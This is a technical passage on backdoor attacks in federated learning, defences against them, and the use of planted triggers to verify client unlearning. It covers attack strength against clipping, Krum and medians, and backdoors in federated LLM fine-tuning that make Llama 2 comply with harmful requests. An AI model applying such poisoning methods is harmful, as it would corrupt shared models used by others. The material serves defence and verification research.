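The simplest precaution is to limit the size of each update. If $\Delta_k$ is client $k$'s update and $\|\Delta_k\|$ its length, the server replaces it with

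$$\frac{\Delta_k}{\max(1,\ \|\Delta_k\|/M)}$$

where $M$ is the cap. Short updates pass unchanged, and the server shrinks longer ones to length $M$ without changing their direction. A server could also reject long updates outright, but Sun and colleagues assume an attacker that knows the cap and stays just below it, in which case rejecting and clipping have the same effect.

In the example with 100 clients, the attacker had to send a weight of 8.50, an update of 8.00, to bring the global weight to 0.58. With a cap of 0.10, the server shrinks this update to 0.10 and computes 0.50 + 0.10/100 = 0.501, which removes nearly all of the attack's effect. An attacker that only poisons its data sends an update of 0.08, which is below the cap, so the server computes 0.5008 as before. A cap loose enough for honest training therefore removes the benefit of scaling but does little against unscaled poisoning.

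The server can also add random noise to the averaged update. Both steps come from differential privacy, a method for limiting how much a model can reveal about any one client. Protecting privacy requires a lot of noise, which lowers clean accuracy, so Sun and colleagues added only enough to limit attacks. This approach is called weak differential privacy and offers little privacy protection.

Noise works less well against an attacker that returns round after round. In the example with the cap, such an attacker can add 0.001 per round, or 0.08 in 80 rounds if the honest clients don't change the weight. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 per round partly cancels out and typically moves the weight by only about 0.009 over the same 80 rounds.

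*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2020) measured the effects of clipping updates and adding noise. On CIFAR-10, clipping updates to a maximum length of 10 reduced the backdoor success rate from 90% to 26%. Clipping to 5 and adding weak noise reduced it to 16%, but the further drop is not necessarily due to the noise, because the cap was also lower. For three Reddit backdoors, clipping left success rates between 60% and 70%, and noise lowered them by only a few more percentage points.

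Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried both steps with 1,000 clients per round and found that the attack still worked when 5% of the clients were malicious. Caps and noise levels strong enough to stop it also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on clean data.

Weak noise also made backdoors fade sooner in one of the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, shortening an ordinary backdoor's lifespan from 17 rounds to 13 and Neurotoxin's from 70 to 41. A little noise affects the ordinary backdoor less because honest training already disturbs its weights, while Neurotoxin's weights otherwise stay still.

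### Medians, Krum and secure aggregation

Instead of limiting each update, the server can use robust aggregation, which replaces the average with a rule that is less sensitive to outliers. To use the median, the server sorts the clients' values for each weight and takes the middle one. If one of five hospitals sends 0.58 and the others send 0.50, the median is 0.50, however far the odd hospital scales its update. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest.

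Under Krum, the server adds up the distances from each client's whole model to its nearest neighbours and adopts the model with the smallest total as the new global model. This can help an attacker when clients' data differ, because honest updates then scatter widely and a backdoored model that stays close to the current global model may have the smallest total. If so, the server adopts the backdoored model without averaging, and the attacker doesn't need to scale its update.

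A rule that discards outliers also discards updates from honest clients with unusual data. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained their word model without an attacker, it predicted 16.2% of words correctly using the median and 19.3% using averaging. If a marked client trains under such a rule, the server may discard much of that client's contribution before anyone tries to unlearn it.

All these rules require the server to see individual updates. Under secure aggregation it sees only their sum, so it cannot compute a median, run Krum or look for suspicious clients. Wehbi and colleagues propose lowering the weight of clients with a poor reputation, which also requires access to individual updates. Clipping is difficult too, because clients would have to clip their own updates, and a malicious client can skip that step unless the cryptographic protocol enforces it. The server can still add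 noise to the sum. Zhang and colleagues state that deployed systems do not use detection methods, because these are incompatible with secure aggregation.

### A certified bound

*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives a mathematical guarantee against certain attacks, including ones that no experiment has tried. In each round, the server clips the weights of the whole global model and adds noise to them. After training, it makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final model and takes a vote among their predictions for each test input. If the vote is clear enough, the method gives a radius for that input. When the attackers' changes to their training examples are smaller than this radius, the answer is the same as it would have been without them.

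The proof bounds the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model after the attack and the model that would have resulted without it. Writing $C$ for a factor that depends on the attack's strength, the bound is

$$C \prod_{t=t_{\text{adv}}+1}^{T} \left(2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\rho_t}{\sigma_t}\right)-1\right)$$

where $t_{\text{adv}}$ is the round of the attack, $T$ the last round, $\rho_t$ the cap on the model's weights, $\sigma_t$ the amount of noise and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. Each round after the attack multiplies the bound by a number below 1. With a cap of twice the noise, that number is about 0.954, and after 50 rounds the bound is less than a tenth of what it was. The bound describes natural fading, since nothing happens in those rounds except honest training, clipping and noise. With a much larger cap, however, the factor is so close to 1 that extra rounds make almost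 no difference, and Xie and colleagues saw the certified radius stop growing for this reason.

The guarantee assumes a convex loss and an attack confined to a single round. The experiments used only logistic regression, which is much simpler than a deep network. The guarantee is also relative to a model that the same clients trained on clean data. Client unlearning requires a comparison with a model trained without the client, so the guarantee does not cover it.

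### The exchange of 2019 and 2020

Sun and colleagues concluded that clipping and weak noise were enough to blunt the attacks they tried, without harming the ordinary task. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) argued that federated learning can still be backdoored. Their edge-case backdoors use inputs that look easy to classify but hardly ever occur in the training or test data. In one example, they labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes "truck". Few honest clients have such pictures, so few train the model to classify them correctly. The attacker also keeps its updates close to honest ones so that clipping removes little from them.

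Wang and colleagues proved that a model robust to backdoors would, in general, also have to be robust to adversarial examples, and achieving that robustness is a major unsolved problem. They also argued that no efficient algorithm is likely to detect every backdoor in a model. Someone testing client unlearning has an easier task than a defender, because the tester knows the trigger and only has to check whether it works.

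### BackFed

The two sides used different attacks and settings, so their results were hard to compare. The BackFed benchmark lets researchers run many attacks and defences under the same conditions. For the CIFAR-10 tests, Dao and colleagues started with a model that 100 clients had trained for 2,000 rounds, with 10 clients in each round. Ten clients were malicious, each with its own data. They attacked whenever the server picked them during the next 300 rounds, and the honest clients then continued training for another 300. A second dataset, FEMNIST, contains handwriting from 3,550 people. Each person is treated as a client, so the differences between clients are natural.

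The table gives results for a fixed pixel pattern. Success rates for the repeated attack are averages over its last 30 rounds. Lifespans are measured in rounds, using a 50% threshold. In the scaled attack, all the malicious clients took part in a single round.

| Server's rule | CIFAR-10, repeated attack | Lifespan | CIFAR-10, one scaled round | FEMNIST, repeated attack | Lifespan | FEMNIST clean accuracy, no attack |
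|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2% | 263 | 99.4% | 65.2% | 48 | 74.8% |
| Clipping | 48.9% | 127 | 0.0% | 66.9% | 51 | 73.3% |
| Median | 59.5% | 6 | 49.8% | 26.4% | 0 | 54.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 20 | 0.8% | 85.6% | 49 | 70.8% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 0 | 75.8% | 0.2% | 0 | 68.2% |

Clipping stopped the scaled attack completely, as Sun and colleagues found for model replacement, but barely affected the repeated, unscaled one. It did not reduce the success rate of edge-case backdoors either, which was 46.6% without clipping and 46.8% with it on CIFAR-10, and 91.6% and 93.8% on FEMNIST. A backdoor that uses an ordinary pixel pattern also survives clipping if the attacker participates often, so rare inputs are not necessary.

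On CIFAR-10, the backdoor had almost the same success rate under plain averaging and under the median, but it lasted 263 rounds under plain averaging and only 6 under the median. This difference may be due less to the median than to the server's learning rate, which the benchmark sets to 0.1 for the defences that use one. A low learning rate would explain both the moderate success rate and the long lifespan under plain averaging. A lifespan of 0 can also mean that the success rate never passed 50%.

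Some well-known methods did worse than their inventors claimed. An attack that divides the trigger among several clients had a success rate of 37.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 58.2% for a single fixed pattern, because the server rarely picked the attackers together. FLAME, a popular defence that filters out suspicious updates, caught only 11.5% of the malicious updates in the fixed-pattern test, and the attack's success rate was 84.2%, higher than with no defence. Krum's variant for detecting malicious clients did much better, but it was given the number of malicious clients in advance.

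The strongest attacks used triggers that the attacker optimises against the model. One of them, IBA, reached a 100% success rate under plain averaging and was still above 50% at the end of the experiment. But such triggers had success rates of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before any malicious client had poisoned the model. They partly exploit weaknesses already in the clean model, which no unlearning method could be expected to remove.

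BackFed also shows that backdoors sometimes barely fade. In its word-prediction test, the trigger "pasta from Astoria tastes" kept a success rate above 95% for 200 rounds after a model-replacement attack. In the Neurotoxin experiments, an ordinary backdoor on the same kind of Reddit data disappeared in 24 rounds. The triggers, attacks and server settings differed, so neither figure shows how fast backdoors fade in general.

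### Fine-tuning language models

The models in BackFed have fewer than 20 million weights. Federated projects with large language models usually start from a pretrained model and fine-tune it with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. For a version of Llama 2 with 6.7 billion weights, there can be about 17 million additional weights to train.

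In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested backdoors in three such models. Ten clients took part in all 20 rounds, and up to four were malicious. In one test, the backdoor was meant to make Llama 2 respond negatively to a trigger. Across five attacks, the success rate averaged 68% with plain averaging, 74% with FLAME and 72% with FreqFed, a defence that looks for unusual frequency patterns in the updates. The paper's own defence, which looks for clients whose updates are too similar to one another, reduced the rate to zero. It relies on the assumption that malicious clients share a goal while honest ones have varied data. If only one client were marked, there would be no such similarity to detect.

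Some of the success rates in this study don't measure a backdoor. Under plain averaging, attacks meant to make Llama 2 comply with harmful requests succeeded on average 47% of the time with the trigger and 44% without it. The fine-tuning had mostly weakened the model's refusals in general, so a test with such a backdoor would mainly measure whether unlearning restored them.

FreqFed did much better in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, which also used ten clients and models with 7 billion weights. FreqFed and Krum kept the success rate near zero as long as fewer than half the clients had poisoned data. One likely reason is that poisoned updates stood out more because the clients' data were similar, whereas in FedGraph they differed.

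In the same study, when only one client in ten had poisoned data, the backdoor's success rate was below 1% even without a defence. With four such clients, it exceeded 60%. A tester who marks only one client under these conditions may have no backdoor to remove, in which case a low success rate after unlearning would not be evidence that the client had been unlearned.

### A control with the same further training

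Many unlearning methods end with extra rounds of training by the remaining clients to restore clean accuracy. Those rounds alone can weaken the backdoor. This also happens outside federated learning. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found that typical language-model backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness after several rounds of fine-tuning on clean data.

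The test therefore needs a control model. When the marked client leaves, the tester makes two copies of the global model. The tester applies the unlearning method, including any extra training, to one copy. The remaining clients train the other copy for the same number of rounds without unlearning. Both copies should have the same clients in each round, the same client data and learning rates, and the same server clipping, noise and aggregation rule. The training method should also match, because the same language-model study found that techniques for preventing a model from forgetting earlier tasks also help preserve its backdoors.

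Suppose the backdoor's success rate is 90% when the client leaves and 15% after unlearning and 20 rounds of training, a fall of 75 percentage points. If the control has fallen to 35% over the same 20 rounds, 55 of those points would have been lost without unlearning, and the unlearning step accounts for only 20. If the control has also fallen to 15%, the test gives no evidence that the unlearning step did anything.

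Because a backdoor can weaken and then return, the tester should measure both models over many rounds and continue for some time after unlearning has finished. Repeating the comparison with different random seeds would show how much of the gap between the two curves is due to chance.

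## The backdoor as a statistical test of deletion

The idea of checking a deletion with a backdoor comes from outside federated learning. Sommer, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning*, considered a company that collects data from many users, trains one model on all of it and sells access to the model's predictions. Users can ask the company to delete their data, but they cannot inspect the model or watch the training, so they have to trust that the company complied.

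Users do control their data before they hand it over. A user who wants to be able to check for deletion later picks a trigger and a target label at random and keeps both secret. The user adds the trigger to some of the data, changes the labels of those examples to the target label and uploads everything. Once the company has trained its model, the user sends it new inputs with the trigger to confirm that the backdoor works. Later the user asks for deletion, sends another batch of triggered inputs and counts how many get the target label. Few should if the company retrained the model without this user's data.

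Here, deletion means only that the company left the user's data out of the training of this model. The files may still be on its disks. The user has to send the queries anonymously, because a company that recognised the user could answer from a separate model trained without that user's data.

### Two hypotheses and a threshold

A model trained without the trigger sometimes gives a triggered input the target label, and a model with the backdoor sometimes does not. The user therefore needs a rule for how many target labels indicate that the data were not deleted. Sommer and colleagues take this rule from standard hypothesis testing. The null hypothesis $H_0$ is that the company deleted the data, and the alternative $H_1$ is that it did not. The backdoor success rate, which is the probability that a triggered input gets the target label, is $q$ under $H_0$ and a higher value $p$ under $H_1$.

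The user sends $n$ triggered inputs and rejects $H_0$, which amounts to accusing the company, if at least $c$ of them get the target label. This can go wrong in two ways. The user may accuse a company that did delete the data, with probability $\alpha$, or clear a company that kept them, with probability $\beta$. If the inputs are independent draws, the number of hits follows a binomial distribution, so

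$$\alpha = \sum_{k=c}^{n} \binom{n}{k} q^k (1-q)^{n-k}, \qquad \beta = \sum_{k=0}^{c-1} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

The user sets the largest tolerable $\alpha$ and takes the smallest threshold $c$ that stays within it. The power of the test, $1-\beta$, is then the chance of catching a company that kept the data. Sommer and colleagues combine both steps in one formula. As printed, the formula can give a threshold one hit too low, but the error rates in their results agree with the two sums above.

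They also call the power "deletion confidence", which is easy to misread. A power of 0.999 means that the user would catch 999 out of 1,000 companies that ignored the request. It does not mean that a company that passes has deleted the data with 99.9% probability, because that probability also depends on how many companies ignore such requests.

To run the test, the user must estimate $p$ and $q$. The user can estimate $p$ by querying the model after training and before asking for deletion. For $q$, the user can query a version of the model from before the upload, or try a random trigger that nobody has planted. Because backdoors fade as training continues, Sommer and colleagues advise measuring both shortly before the request. If the two estimates are close, the user knows in advance that the test will not work.

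### A worked example

Suppose $q$ is 0.10, the user sends 30 triggered pictures, and the tolerable $\alpha$ is 0.001. If the company deleted the data, its model would produce three hits on average, with a 0.0020 chance of nine or more and a 0.0005 chance of ten or more. Only the second probability is below $\alpha$, so the threshold is ten hits.

If the company kept everything and $p$ is 0.957, the user can expect almost 29 hits. The chance of getting fewer than ten is about $2 \times 10^{-22}$, so a company that ignored the request has practically no chance of passing.

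Now suppose the company's unlearning was incomplete and lowered the success rate only to 0.30. The user can expect nine hits. The chance of getting fewer than ten is 0.59, so the company passes the test more often than not. *TruVRF* (Zhou, Fu and Dai, 2024) calls a provider that removes only part of the requested data a lazy server. An honest provider can also leave some of the data's influence in the model if it uses a fast unlearning method that only approximates retraining.

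A success rate of 0.30 does not mean that 30% of the user's influence is left. On a set of news articles, Sommer and colleagues found that a backdoor worked almost every time when users had marked 30% of their data, and marking more made little difference. A provider could therefore delete much of a user's marked articles and hardly change the success rate. The relation between the amount of data left and the number of hits depends on the model and the trigger, but the user does not need to know this relation to run the test.

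More queries make the test more sensitive. With 100 triggered pictures, the threshold rises to 21 hits, and the test misses a backdoor with a success rate of 0.30 only 1.6% of the time. Someone with a pixel pattern and a large test set can send thousands of queries, but the test is then limited by the estimate of $q$. With 10,000 queries, the threshold is about 1,094 hits, or 10.9%. If the true baseline is 11% and the user assumed 10%, the user will accuse an honest company more than half the time. Two models retrained without the user can easily differ by one percentage point, so beyond some number of queries, sending more helps only if the tester has measured the baseline just as carefully.

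### Passing is not proof of deletion

The user assumes that the company deleted the data and rejects that assumption only if the count makes it very implausible. This is sensible when the outcome may be an accusation, but a company that kept the data can pass because the user sent too few queries or because the backdoor was weak from the start.

To use the count as evidence of deletion, the tester should work out which success rates it rules out. If none of 30 triggered pictures gets the target label, the tester can rule out success rates above about 10% with 95% confidence. Nine hits also pass in the example, but they don't rule out a success rate of 45% at that confidence level, because a model with that rate would produce nine or fewer hits about 7% of the time. Reporting only "passed" hides this difference, so testers should always report the number of hits and queries with the verdict.

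### Five datasets, with and without a defence

Sommer and colleagues tried the test on four sets of images and one of news articles. In the experiments below, 5% of the users marked half of their data, each using their own trigger and target label. For most images the trigger was four randomly chosen pixels, and for the news articles it was four random words that replaced four of the last fifteen words. The error rate $\beta$ is for 30 queries and an $\alpha$ of 0.001.

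| Dataset | Classes | $p$ | $q$ | $\beta$ | $p$ with defence | $q$ with defence | $\beta$ with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST (handwritten characters) | 10 | 95.60% | 10.98% | 3.2 × 10⁻²² | 66.61% | 10.46% | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| FEMNIST | 10 | 99.98% | 8.48% | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷⁷ | 71.03% | 10.25% | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95.67% | 7.75% | 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴ | 75.90% | 10.99% | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
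| ImageNet (photographs) | 1,000 | 93.87% | 0.08% | 2.0 × 10⁻³⁴ | 85.16% | 0.11% | 2.4 × 10⁻²³ |
| AG News | 4 | 95.64% | 26.49% | 6.6 × 10⁻¹² | – | – | – |

The marking cost the models very little. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 90.54% with the marked data and 91.03% without any.

In the right-hand columns, the company keeps the data and tries to disable the backdoors with Neural Cleanse, a defence that searches for small patterns which push inputs towards one label and then trains the model to ignore them. The search adjusts an input gradually, which is impossible with words, so there are no such results for AG News. On EMNIST, the defence lowered the success rate from 95.60% to 66.61%. With 30 queries, a company that kept the data would still pass only about once in 20,000 attempts.

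That figure assumes that the company was already running the defence when the user measured $p$. If the company starts it only after the deletion request, the user will overestimate $p$ and think the test more powerful than it is. The company may also know which examples to target. In *Really Unlearned?*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) object that backdoor tests check the same samples that appear in the deletion request, so a provider that has them can correct the model's answers to them without unlearning anything. They propose using one set of samples for the request and another for the check. In federated learning the server never receives the client's examples, which makes this kind of cheating harder.

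An error rate of $10^{-22}$ understates the risk in practice, because it covers only the chance of an unlucky draw of 30 pictures when $p$ and $q$ have exactly their average values. Individual users differ from the average, and for some the error is much larger. The chance that a single user would end up with a $\beta$ of 0.001 or more was 2.1% on EMNIST, 3.8% on CIFAR-10 and 8.1% on AG News. Pooling the results of three users reduced this chance to below 0.001% on all the image datasets and to 0.04% on AG News.

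The experiments also leave out partial removal. For most datasets, the researchers set aside a fifth of the users before training and treated them as "deleted". For ImageNet, they used new triggers that no user had planted. They never ran an unlearning method, so the table compares models trained on all of a user's data with models trained on none of it, which is where the test works best. Sommer and colleagues did suggest that a provider could use their test to measure how well approximate deletion methods work, and researchers on client unlearning now mostly use it this way.

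### The right baseline

The values of $q$ in the table are close to one divided by the number of classes: about 10% for ten classes, 0.1% for a thousand and 25% for four. Sommer and colleagues describe this as the accuracy of random guessing. The values are about the same, but the model does not pick labels at random. It classifies more than 90% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and altering a few pixels should not change that if the model has never learned to respond to them.

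The more likely explanation is that some of the test pictures belong to the target class already, as in the "bird" experiment of Bagdasaryan and colleagues. Let $s$ be the share of test inputs that belong to the target class, $a$ the share of those that the model gets right, and $e$ the rate at which it mistakes other inputs for the target class. Then

$$q = s\,a + (1-s)\,e$$

With ten equal classes, $s$ is 0.1. A model with 91% accuracy mislabels 9% of the pictures, and if these errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, $e$ is 0.01. The baseline is then 0.1 × 0.91 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.10. About nine tenths of it comes from pictures whose correct label is the target label.

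If the tester leaves out pictures of the target class, only $e$ remains and the baseline falls to about 1%. Papers that exclude these pictures but still treat 10% as the success rate of a clean model would accept a rate about ten times what a model trained without the trigger should have.

Leaving out pictures that actually belong to the target class also makes the test stronger. With a baseline of 1% and 30 queries, the threshold falls from ten hits to four. The incomplete removal in the example had a success rate of 30% on all pictures, but about ten of those percentage points came from actual members of the target class, so the rate on the other pictures was about 22%. The chance that this removal passes drops from 0.59 to about 0.07, with the same model and the same number of queries. A high baseline weakens the test. On AG News, where the baseline is 26.49%, the threshold is 17 hits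 out of 30, and a backdoor that still worked half the time would pass in about 71% of attempts.

One divided by the number of classes is also wrong when the classes differ in size, as they usually do in medicine. For example, a collection of 16,619 chest X-rays that appears later in this section contains 8,851 normal images, 6,069 of pneumonia and 1,699 of COVID-19. On test images with the same mix, an accurate model without a backdoor would reach a success rate of about 53% if the target label were "normal" and about 10% if it were "COVID-19", while the rule of thumb gives 33% for both.

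The safest baseline is the trigger's success rate on a model retrained without the marked client, measured on the same triggered inputs. This accounts for triggers that push even a clean model towards the target label, as some optimised triggers in the BackFed benchmark did. A client that cannot retrain the model can measure its trigger's success rate before planting the backdoor.

### VeriFi: a client checks its own removal

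Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022) brought the idea to federated learning in *VeriFi*. They argue that the right to be forgotten is of little use to a client that cannot check the result, and propose a "right to verify" as well. In their scheme, a client that wants to leave tells the server, then marks its copy of the model, for instance by training it on pictures with a trigger. The client sends the marked copy to the server, which averages it with the others and starts to unlearn the client. The client keeps downloading the global model for some rounds and tests each version on its markers. If the score has dropped by at least an agreed amount $\delta$, the client accepts that it has been unlearned and leaves.

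The division of roles suits federated learning well in some ways. The client plants the trigger and runs the queries itself, so neither the server nor the other clients need to know that a trigger exists. Since the client receives the whole global model, it can run as many queries as it likes and can measure $q$ before it plants anything. It also doesn't need the anonymous access that Sommer and colleagues require. However, the server knows which client receives each copy, so a dishonest server could send the leaving client a special model. Clients would notice this if they compared their copies.

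The client also has to stay in the federation while it checks. Gao and colleagues point out that a long checking period may be unfair to the other clients, because the departing client keeps receiving improved models that it no longer contributes to. A client that leaves at once can only query whatever product the federation eventually releases.

They tested five kinds of markers and seven unlearning methods on seven datasets. In each round, 10 of 100 clients took part, all with equal amounts of data. For the backdoor marker on CIFAR-10, the leaving client stamped a 5 × 5 white square on 30% of its pictures and labelled them "airplane". The backdoor's success rate was 84.8% in the marked model and 0.0% after retraining. One would expect a baseline of zero if the triggered pictures came from classes other than airplane.

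On the two medical datasets, one of them the chest X-rays, and on two others with large pictures, the success rate after marking was no better than chance, so the marker could not be used to verify unlearning. On CIFAR-10 the marker also failed when the server used a robust rule instead of averaging, where the rate after marking was only 6.2% with Krum and 9.8% with the median. It worked less well when more clients took part in each round, when the square was smaller or more transparent, and when the client marked its copy late in training. In all these cases, a client that checked only the rate after unlearning would see a low number and could mistake it for evidence that it had been unlearned.

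The rule for leaving is weaker than the test of Sommer and colleagues because it uses the drop in the score without accounting for the drop expected if the server does nothing. Gao and colleagues measured that expected drop elsewhere in their paper. When the client left and the server did not unlearn it, the success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 84.8% after marking to 30.4% at the end of training, a drop of about 54 percentage points. With any $\delta$ smaller than that, a server that did nothing would have passed by the end of training. Three unlearning methods that subtract the client's past updates ended with success rates between 30.2% and 30.4%, so they had no measurable effect by this standard.

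### What a late marker measures

In these experiments, the client trained for more than a hundred rounds before it marked its copy in round 110, and the server began unlearning ten rounds later. The trigger was therefore in the model only briefly, while the client's ordinary data had influenced it from the beginning. A server could remove the trigger by going back to the global model of round 109, but that model still contains all of the client's earlier contributions.

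Gao and colleagues found the same problem when they considered a remaining client that kept an old copy of the global model and resubmitted it after the leaver had gone. They used a different marker, a string of bits written into the weights. If the copy dated from the marking period, the marker reappeared and the leaver could notice. A copy from any other time brought back the leaver's contribution without changing the marker score.

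They also compared the scores on the markers with the scores on the leaving client's own data, before and after retraining. The two scores changed together for most kinds of markers, but not for the backdoor.

Marking the data from the first round would avoid the problem, but the client would have to decide at the outset that it might later want to check. Zhou and colleagues raise a related objection to backdoor markers in general: nobody can add them to data that someone else already holds. A client in a federation still has its data and can mark them at any time, but marking them later does not mark what the model has already learned from them.

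### Other testers and later schemes

One party can plant the trigger and another can use it to check for deletion. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, distinguishes between the data owner, the model provider and an auditor, who may be the owner or an outsider. An outside auditor needs the trigger, the target label, access to the model and some idea of the success rate before and after a genuine deletion. The owner has to reveal the trigger to this auditor, and its secrecy then depends on both of them.

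Nguyen, Tuler de Oliveira and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* that the remaining clients also want to know that the removal left their own contributions intact. They cannot check this with the departing client's trigger. Querying a model shows the user only how it behaves now. The same paper notes that queries alone can never establish that the server ran the unlearning algorithm it promised, which would require something like a cryptographic proof.

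Other versions of the test cover different kinds of federation or use different signals. *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026), another survey, mentions a backdoor check for vertical federated learning, in which the participants hold different facts about the same people, such as a bank and a shop with common customers. DuplexGuard is the most interesting departure among the schemes that Xue and colleagues describe, because it reverses the signal. The owner prepares two sets of data so that the first keeps the backdoor in the second inactive. Once the provider removes the first set, the backdoor starts to work. A successful deletion therefore produces hits, and a low count can no longer be mistaken for one. The drawback is that every model from which the provider has correctly deleted the data contains a working backdoor.

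### When several clients plant triggers

Laboratory tests of client unlearning usually mark only one client. If every client had a right to verify deletion, many would plant triggers in the same model. These triggers can interfere with one another, causing a test to miss a client's remaining influence or to detect influence that has been removed.

A false accusation can arise when two clients choose similar triggers and the same target label. Sommer and colleagues found that a few of their "deleted" users measured high backdoor success rates, although the model had never been trained on their data. They suspect that other users, whose data were still in the model, had similar triggers. Image models learn to treat slightly shifted or rotated pictures alike, so they probably do the same with slightly different triggers. Such cases became more frequent on EMNIST as more users marked their data,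 but were much rarer on ImageNet, where users had a thousand target labels to choose from.

Different target labels cause the opposite problem. *Coward* (Li, Gu et al., 2025) planted two backdoors in the same CIFAR-10 model, one after the other. The first used a slight warping of the image, and the second used a pixel pattern with a different target label. As the model learned the second backdoor, the success rate of the first fell steadily, and much further than it did under ordinary fine-tuning. This experiment did not use federated learning, but *Act in Collusion* (Liu, Man et al., 2024) found a similar effect in a federated setting. Three clients planted white blocks in different corners of traffic-sign images, each with its own target label. When a new backdoor began to work, the success rate of an earlier one often dropped sharply.

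*Coward* explains this by where the network represents triggered pictures. They look like nothing in the ordinary data, so the model places them together in a region away from all the normal classes. If two triggers have the same target label, the region can have that label and both backdoors work. If the labels differ, the later trigger changes the region's label and the earlier backdoor stops working. *Infighting in the Dark* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar explanation for attackers who do not know about one another, in which they compete for the same little-used neurons and the strongest wins.

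Multiple backdoors do not always conflict. Nguyen and colleagues report that independent attackers, each with its own trigger and target label, successfully planted their backdoors, whether they attacked in one round or several.

Suppression is the more dangerous effect for a deletion test. Suppose one hospital plants a trigger with the label "normal" and another later plants one with the label "pneumonia". The first hospital then asks the server to remove its contribution. The server does nothing, but the second trigger has already suppressed the first, so the first hospital concludes that the removal worked. If both had used the same label, the second hospital's continued training might keep the first hospital's trigger working even after a genuine removal, and the first hospital would wrongly accuse the server of ignoring its request.

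Sommer and colleagues suggest that each user plant several triggers with different labels and judge deletion by the one with the lowest success rate. This protects honest providers, since one clash can no longer lead to an accusation. But it makes suppression worse, because data can look deleted if any one of the triggers fades or is overridden by another user's. The user's own triggers might also compete, since they have different labels. Measuring $p$ just before the request would reveal a trigger that has already been lost, and a control model without the unlearning step would reveal one that disappears afterwards. Limiting the number of marked clients is simpler, but then not every client can verify deletion.

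### The cost of real backdoors in a shared model

Such a marker is a working backdoor, and every client receives it with the global model. Anyone who learns the trigger can use it. The white square in VeriFi made the model classify dogs as airplanes, which is harmless, but a square that made a diagnostic model output "normal" would be harmful. The backdoor is present from the moment the client plants it, and the test relies on it remaining if the server fails to remove the client.

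Gao and colleagues measured how much of the backdoor remained at the end of training. With no unlearning, the trigger still worked on 58% of the test inputs on MNIST, 55% on a set of spoken commands and 30% on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the three methods that subtract past updates left rates between 56% and 59%. Krum and the median removed this leftover backdoor, but under those rules the model had hardly learned the marker in the first place. Good defenses against backdoors therefore make this test unusable, so a federation in which the test works is also open to anyone else who wants to plant a trigger.

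For this reason, VeriFi recommends markers without a trigger. In the best-performing version, the client collects the examples that the global model gets most wrong and keeps those from the most common class, say sevens that the model tends to read as twos. It labels these sevens as twos and trains its copy of the model until it is confident in the wrong answer. If the server then removes the client, this confidence should disappear. The marker has no pattern that an outsider could stamp on other pictures, and it also survived Krum and the median.

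It still consists of deliberately mislabelled data, however, and on CIFAR-10 it lowered clean accuracy at the end of training by 2.82 percentage points, compared with 0.53 for the backdoor marker. Gao and colleagues rank the backdoor last of the five markers, but partly because of the security risk. Another marker was worse at distinguishing unlearning methods in their measurements.

Sommer and colleagues suggest that a provider testing its own deletion procedure could instead give all the triggers a target label that the finished product never uses. Someone who discovered a trigger could then only make the model return a meaningless answer. This would also solve the baseline problem, since no ordinary picture belongs to such a class and a clean model should almost never choose it. But the model needs an extra class, so in a federation the server and the other clients would have to agree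 to the marking beforehand. Sharing one label would also make the triggers less likely to suppress one another but more likely to cause false accusations.

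## How unlearning methods are scored with a backdoor

Researchers who develop unlearning methods avoid most of the difficulties a departing client faces, because they run the server and all the clients, know the trigger, and can retrain a model without the marked client. They use the backdoor to compare methods, and most follow roughly the same procedure.

Researchers divide a public dataset among a few clients and pick one as the marked client. They stamp a trigger on a fixed share of its training images and change their labels to the target label. All the clients then train a global model by federated averaging, and the researchers record its backdoor success rate and clean accuracy. They apply the unlearning method, often let the remaining clients train for a few more rounds, and measure both rates again. They also train a model from scratch without the marked client and test it on the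 same images. A good unlearning method brings both rates close to those of the retrained model in much less time than retraining takes.

The success rate has to be read together with clean accuracy, because a ruined model also has a low success rate. Halfway through one experiment by Halimi and colleagues, a digit classifier had a success rate of 0.0%, but its clean accuracy had fallen to 15.46%, not much better than guessing. Clean accuracy alone doesn't show unlearning either, since a server that does nothing leaves it unchanged.

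Most of the methods that researchers test this way belong to three families, and each weakens the trigger for a different reason.

### Subtracting the client's updates

Wu, Zhu and colleagues, in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, describe a method for a malicious client that will not cooperate. They had first presented it in a 2022 preprint. The server subtracts everything the client ever contributed:

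$$w' = w_T - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t$$

Here $w_T$ is the final global model, $N$ the number of clients and $\Delta_t$ the marked client's update in round $t$. The server needs to keep only a running total for each client. But as Romandini and colleagues point out, it must know which client sent each update, so the method does not work with secure aggregation.

Subtracting a client's updates leaves in place the corrections that other clients made in response to them. In the one-weight example with five hospitals, the four honest hospitals return the weight to 0.50 in every round, and the average across all five stays at 0.516. After ten rounds, the poisoned hospital's updates have added 0.131 in total, and the others' corrections have cancelled most of that. If the server subtracts the 0.131, the corrections remain and the weight falls to 0.385. This removes the backdoor but leaves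 the weight 0.115 away from the 0.50 that a retrained model would have, compared with 0.016 before the subtraction.

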